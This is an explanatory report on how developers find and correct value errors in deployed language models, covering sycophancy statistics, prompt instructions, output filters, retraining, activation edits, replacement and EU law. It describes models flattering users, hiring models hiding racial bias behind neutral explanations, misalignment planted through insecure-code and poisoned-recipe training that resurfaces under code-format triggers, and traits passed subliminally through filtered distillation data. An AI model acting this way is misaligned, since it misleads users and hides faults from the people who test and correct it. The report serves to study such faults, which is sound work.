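In OpenAI's targeted tests, sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. In early measurements from real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

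OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange." An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users can now choose ChatGPT's personality and decide how warm it should be, but those most at risk from flattery may be the ones who choose more of it.

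Other companies' models also side with users too readily. Cheng and colleagues gave requests for personal advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Human respondents approved of the asker's behavior 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. Lee shows that English-language news reports were wrong to call this "49 percent more often," because the most agreeable model, Meta's Llama, reached 94 percent. In about 2,000 cases where most readers of an internet forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

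Anthropic gave a much lower figure for its own model, Claude. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, the company reported sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, partly by whether Claude pushed back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea.

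These percentages can't be used to rank the companies, because each study defined sycophancy differently and used different conversations. Agreement is also not always a fault, since a model that changes its answer when a user objects may be correcting a mistake rather than abandoning a correct answer. Research summarized by Tech Policy Press found that models were more likely to agree when users included evidence with their claims, which is useful if the evidence is good but dangerous if it is false.

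Nothing in these measurements suggests that a version as extreme as HH has returned to ChatGPT. Some users still complain that its flattery is as bad as ever, but a reporter's five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* did not support the complaint. Milder sycophancy persists across the industry, and user ratings may be only one of its causes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines small, openly released models at successive stages of training to find where sycophancy originates, including the stage when they learn to imitate examples, before any reward is applied. If those examples contain flattery, correcting the weight given to user approval will remove only part of the problem.

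## Ways to correct a value error in a deployed AI model

Researchers could find and remove the race term in the kidney formula, but a large language model's values are spread across all its weights, the numbers it learns in training. One version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 has 397 billion weights, and no single one represents honesty or flattery. Developers identify a model's values mainly by studying its answers to requests.

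*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) splits Anthropic's document on the values it wants its Claude models to have into criteria that a grader can score one by one. Each criterion counts for an adjustable share of the training reward, somewhat like a coefficient in a formula. A developer can read and change these shares, but a change affects the model only through more training, and it may shift behaviors that no criterion covers. The paper therefore includes criteria for qualities that were not meant to change, such as accuracy and clarity.

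*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested whether individual traits could be turned up and down inside finished models. It concludes that traits do not work like sliders, because some resisted adjustment and some pairs of adjustable traits interfered with each other.

Developers have five main ways to correct a finished model. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that runs its own model and already knows what is wrong.

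| Correction | What changes | Time to reach users | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Text the model receives with each request | Hours | Every weight |
| Output filter | A second model that checks requests or answers | Days to weeks | The model behind the filter |
| Further training | Some or all weights | Weeks | Habits that the new examples do not reach |
| Direct edit | A few weights, or the model's internal signals during use | Days to weeks | Most of the model |
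| Replacement | The whole model | A day for an old version, months for a new one | Copies held by others |

### New instructions

Changing a model's standing instructions is the quickest correction, and OpenAI tried it first against GPT-4o's flattery. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how well such instructions prevent bias in hiring. They gave language models real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether each applicant should get an interview. Every request included one of four warnings against bias.

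The warnings worked when the models had only a short description of the task, and applicants of different races had nearly equal chances. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details about the employer, such as its name, location and culture. With details from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored Black applicants over White ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The models also favored women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

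Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but the gap came back when the employer wanted only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer would not have found bias by checking the models' explanations, which never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed.

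An instruction that corrects a value error in a simple test can still fail in ordinary use, because the tendency remains in the model's weights and nobody can test every context in which it might reappear.

### Output filters

A filter checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks whatever breaks a policy. Older filters learned one fixed policy from labeled examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss-safeguard models that read a written policy each time they are used, so staff can change the policy by editing a document.

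OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies to each text, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3 percent of texts right, compared with 32.5 percent for the general model it came from. Accuracy on any single policy would be higher. OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better. Reading a policy is also slow, so OpenAI's internal version checks only texts that a faster filter has picked out, and it sometimes finishes after the user has received the answer.

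Editing the policy may not change the filter's decisions. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,000 cases built from 265 images. Almost every image was acceptable under one policy and forbidden under another. For example, a medical education site might allow a nude image that a family site would block. The paired score in the table credits a model only when it changes its decision correctly as the policy changes.

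| Model | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4, a specialized filter, did about as well as guessing and almost never adjusted to the policy. *SingGuard* (2026) suggests this is because filters learn a shortcut from the look of the content to a fixed label. Song and colleagues trained their own filter on matched pairs, in which the same image is allowed in one case and blocked in the other. That filter did much better, but its accuracy still fell from 86.3 percent on familiar kinds of policy to 69.9 percent on new ones. People scored about 89 percent.

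An output filter is more useful for a chatbot than for a model that scores people. It can stop a chatbot from praising a dangerous plan, but if a hiring model scores an applicant too low, blocking that score does not produce the right one.

### Further training

Developers can also train the model on examples of the behavior they want. Retraining the whole model can change every weight, which can alter behavior on tasks unrelated to the error. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) therefore calls for automated tests against a fixed record of the old behavior, and for keeping the old version in case the new one has to be withdrawn. Many companies limit the risk by training only a small add-on or a few layers.

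Further training may hide an error instead of removing it. Earlier work had shown that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also starts giving harmful or hateful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this fault in GPT-4o and then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation.

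On eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", the repaired model gave almost no bad answers. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python code, a format that resembled the original bad training data, bad answers rose to 0.41 percent, while the original GPT-4o gave none. This rate is low, but most testers would never have thought to try that format.

The effect was much larger when good and bad examples were mixed in a single round of training. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions but to 22.3 percent of those in code format. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the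 user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues introduced these faults on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial models. But they do show that a developer who corrects an error should test in settings that resemble the data that caused it. For GPT-4o's flattery, that would mean testing in conversations like those users had given a thumbs-up.

A corrected error can also return. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the bad answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. But this result partly reflected the style of the answers, because the safe ones in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared,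 and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. A company's correction may therefore not survive further training by its customers.

### Direct edits

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers can subtract the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another to get a direction. How far a new text's activations lie along this direction indicates which kind it resembles.

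Karvonen and Marks used this method after their written warnings failed. They found directions for race and sex from a set of invented scenarios, and then corrected the activations at every layer while the model read a résumé:

new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about White people average 2 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 6. The edit moves every applicant to the midpoint, 4, so the later layers cannot use that direction to tell applicants apart.

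The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only racial signal in the résumé was membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. Because the researchers had built the edit from other material, this is good evidence that it generalizes. The edit lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma 3.

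The edit could be tested only on open models, because it requires access to the model's activations. An employer that rents GPT-4o or Claude over the internet can change the model's instructions but not its activations.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent edit to the weights. A laboratory run by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London downloaded two Qwen models to change their answers on contested political and historical subjects. The researchers found the direction in the models' internal representations that separated prompts about these subjects from neutral ones. They then changed selected weights to reduce their output along that direction, making most of the change where it would least affect the models' other predictions. Finally, they trained the models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that followed a document called the Public AI Constitution.

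On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' scores for these subjects rose by about 75 points. Their average score on 18 other tests stayed within a point of where it started, and refusals of unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 points. This is the most impressive result for any of the methods here, but in the same report the larger model fell from 66.7 to 42.2 on a robustness test, and from 95.9 to 78.8 on deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The smaller model barely changed on either. Five AI judges decided which answers were better, so the 75-point gain measures agreement with a particular view of what makes an answer fair.

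### Side effects on other behavior

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often an edit to one behavior changes others. They pushed the activations of three small open models along one direction at a time, at five strengths, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviors. Each push significantly changed about 22 to 33 behaviors besides the intended one. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas pushing in a random direction changed scores by less than 0.01.

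The side effects were not symmetric. In one model, making answers more thorough also made them more open about uncertainty, but making them more open about uncertainty made them less thorough. The similarity between two directions, which developers sometimes use to judge whether one edit will disturb another behavior, explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method did better, correctly predicting whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases.

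Inker and colleagues could calculate the side effects of refitting the kidney equation before anyone used the new version, but the developer of a language model has to choose which behaviors to test and may miss an important one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for instance, reduced sycophancy in two open models by pushing them toward roles such as skeptic and judge. The edited models still answered 16 factual questions correctly, but the paper did not test whether the edits harmed their general abilities.

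### Replacement and the copies that remain

Replacing a model removes a fault only if the replacement doesn't share it. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, models from three companies developed the same bias in the same context, so an employer who switched from one to another would have gained little.

New models also don't reach everyone at the same time. In late 2026 OpenAI released a new version of Rosalind, its model for life scientists. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that it was off by default for business customers, whose administrators had two weeks to try it, and that some customers could keep using the older version. Many developers build on a fixed version because an update could change how their product behaves. Staying on a fixed version protects them from unexpected changes like GPT-4o's flattery, but it also means they don't receive corrections.

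A company can eventually shut down a frozen version of a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot shut down copies that others run from downloaded weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under an open license. It advises against using the models as chatbots, but tested their safety in conversation because it knew that someone might use them that way. If OpenAI finds an error in them, it can publish a better version and ask people to switch.

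Altered copies of a model are even harder to correct. Thomson Reuters used its edited Qwen models as a stage in building Thomson, a family of models for legal, tax and news work. If Alibaba corrected an error in Qwen, the correction would not reach Thomson, and the same edit might not work on Thomson's changed weights. Thomson Reuters would have to learn of the error, test for it and fix it separately.

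### Values that pass through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, can pass the teacher's values to models that share none of its weights. If the text contains flattery, the student will learn to flatter, and a developer can try to remove those passages. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them, an effect they named subliminal learning.

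Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment and repeat it:

1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a student on the remaining lists without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

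The student often says that it prefers cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in Qwen only for a few animals. The effect was also mostly absent when the teacher and student came from different model families. A likely reason is that the training moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which also transfers other behavior if the two models started out alike.

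Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common technique called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9 percent, not far above the 8.9 percent for a model with no such training.

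Their title is too strong, though. OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models for customers, so the researchers could not explain the strong results with GPT-4o. Other studies from 2026 also suggest a wider problem. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), later experiments transferred traits between different model families, even when the data had been filtered and paraphrased.

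*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises the possibility that filtering itself can help pass the trait to the student. Its filter removed 39 to 84 percent of the biased teacher's examples but almost none of the control teachers'. Which tasks survived might therefore carry information about the teacher, even if every remaining example is harmless. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the trait still passed in larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

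Researchers have started to look for hidden traits without knowing in advance what they are. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains student models on several datasets from one teacher model and compares how the students' weights change. The skills vary by dataset, but the teacher's trait should appear in all of them. Researchers can then amplify the common change to see what it does, or remove it. The method recovered preferences for animals, but nobody has shown that it would find a subtle value error in a commercial model.

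A company that withdraws a model should be careful about what it trains the replacement on. If the replacement starts from the same base model and is trained on the withdrawn model's answers, it may inherit the error even after staff have deleted every bad answer they can find.

### What a look-back would need

The kidney and NFL look-backs relied on old test results. A look-back at decisions made with a language model would need more:

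- the exact version of the model, with its instructions, settings and any filter
- the full input, such as a résumé or a loan application
- the output
- the decision that a person or another system made with it
- a way to reach the person it affected

A model's version number is of little use if the company has deleted the model. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This would let it rerun an old model if someone had kept the inputs.

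Even with complete records, it may be uncertain whether a correction would have changed a past decision, because a language model can produce different outputs for the same request. If a hiring model recommends an applicant in 3 of 10 runs and the corrected model recommends the same applicant in 7 of 10, nobody can say whether the correction would have changed the original decision. An employer could invite back every applicant whose chances rose by more than a set amount, or have a person read those applications again. Either approach requires a cut-off, and choosing it is another value judgment.

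Keeping all this material conflicts with privacy. European data protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and often lets people have it erased. Rejected applicants may have good reason to want their résumés deleted. But Dexter Welch's restored waiting time depended on a 12-year-old blood test, and an employer that deletes applications after a year could not make a similar correction.

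An employer that kept only the scores, the model version and each applicant's contact details could warn people and invite them to apply again, but could not recalculate their results. To find out which groups an error harmed, the employer may also need data on applicants' race or health, which it usually has no other reason to record. The EU made this somewhat easier in July 2026, when it widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

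Storing every private chatbot conversation in case of a future error would itself be harmful. To notify users, an option OpenAI had after GPT-4o's flattery, a company needs only a list of which accounts used which version on which days, and does not have to read anything they wrote.

### Published values and retirement dates

A correction starts with someone deciding that the model's behavior is wrong, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents that help with this decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as "the final authority on our vision for Claude." The current version covers the company's main general-purpose models, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in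 latest article*.

These documents let outsiders show that a model falls short of its maker's standard, as GPT-4o did. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution and promises to report the differences. But neither document gives users a way to demand a correction, and the companies can change the standard. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, adding guidance on teenagers and on requests that rest on false claims. OpenAI revised it again on October 29. A revision changes the company's goal but leaves models already in use the same until someone corrects or replaces them.

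Companies also decide when to retire old versions. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* refers readers to a separate list of versions the company plans to shut down. A long notice period helps customers who depend on a version, but it also keeps any error in use for longer. A company could reasonably give less notice when it retires a version because of harm than when it only has a newer one to offer.

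### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that can force a correction. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that analyze résumés, mark school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organizations that use it (Article 20). High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which providers and users must retain for at least six months.

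None of these duties applied to hiring, exam or loan systems in late 2026. They were due to start that August, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. They now start on December 2, 2027 for these systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and in 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

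Even after that date, the duty to correct in Article 20 applies to the system and does not require an employer to reconsider applicants whom a faulty system has already turned down. Six months of logs would not support much review of past decisions anyway. The Act does require organizations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, so applicants would at least know that they might have been affected.

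The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are further along. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, ask providers to reduce serious risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The July amendments gave its AI Office a larger role in enforcement. But the Commission can act only if a provider breaks its obligations or a model poses a very large-scale risk. A mild tendency to flatter users, or a bias that appears in one company's hiring prompt, might not meet either condition. A recall also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

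The Act assigns responsibility according to how a model is used, so an employer that turns a general chatbot into a résumé screener can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the duty to correct it. An employer that rents the model cannot retrain it or edit its activations. It can add a filter, switch to another model, stop using AI to screen applicants, or rewrite the instructions, though rewriting them failed in Karvonen and Marks's more realistic tests. The US rule on clinical decision tools has a related gap, because a language model can infer race from the name of a college even when race is not an input.
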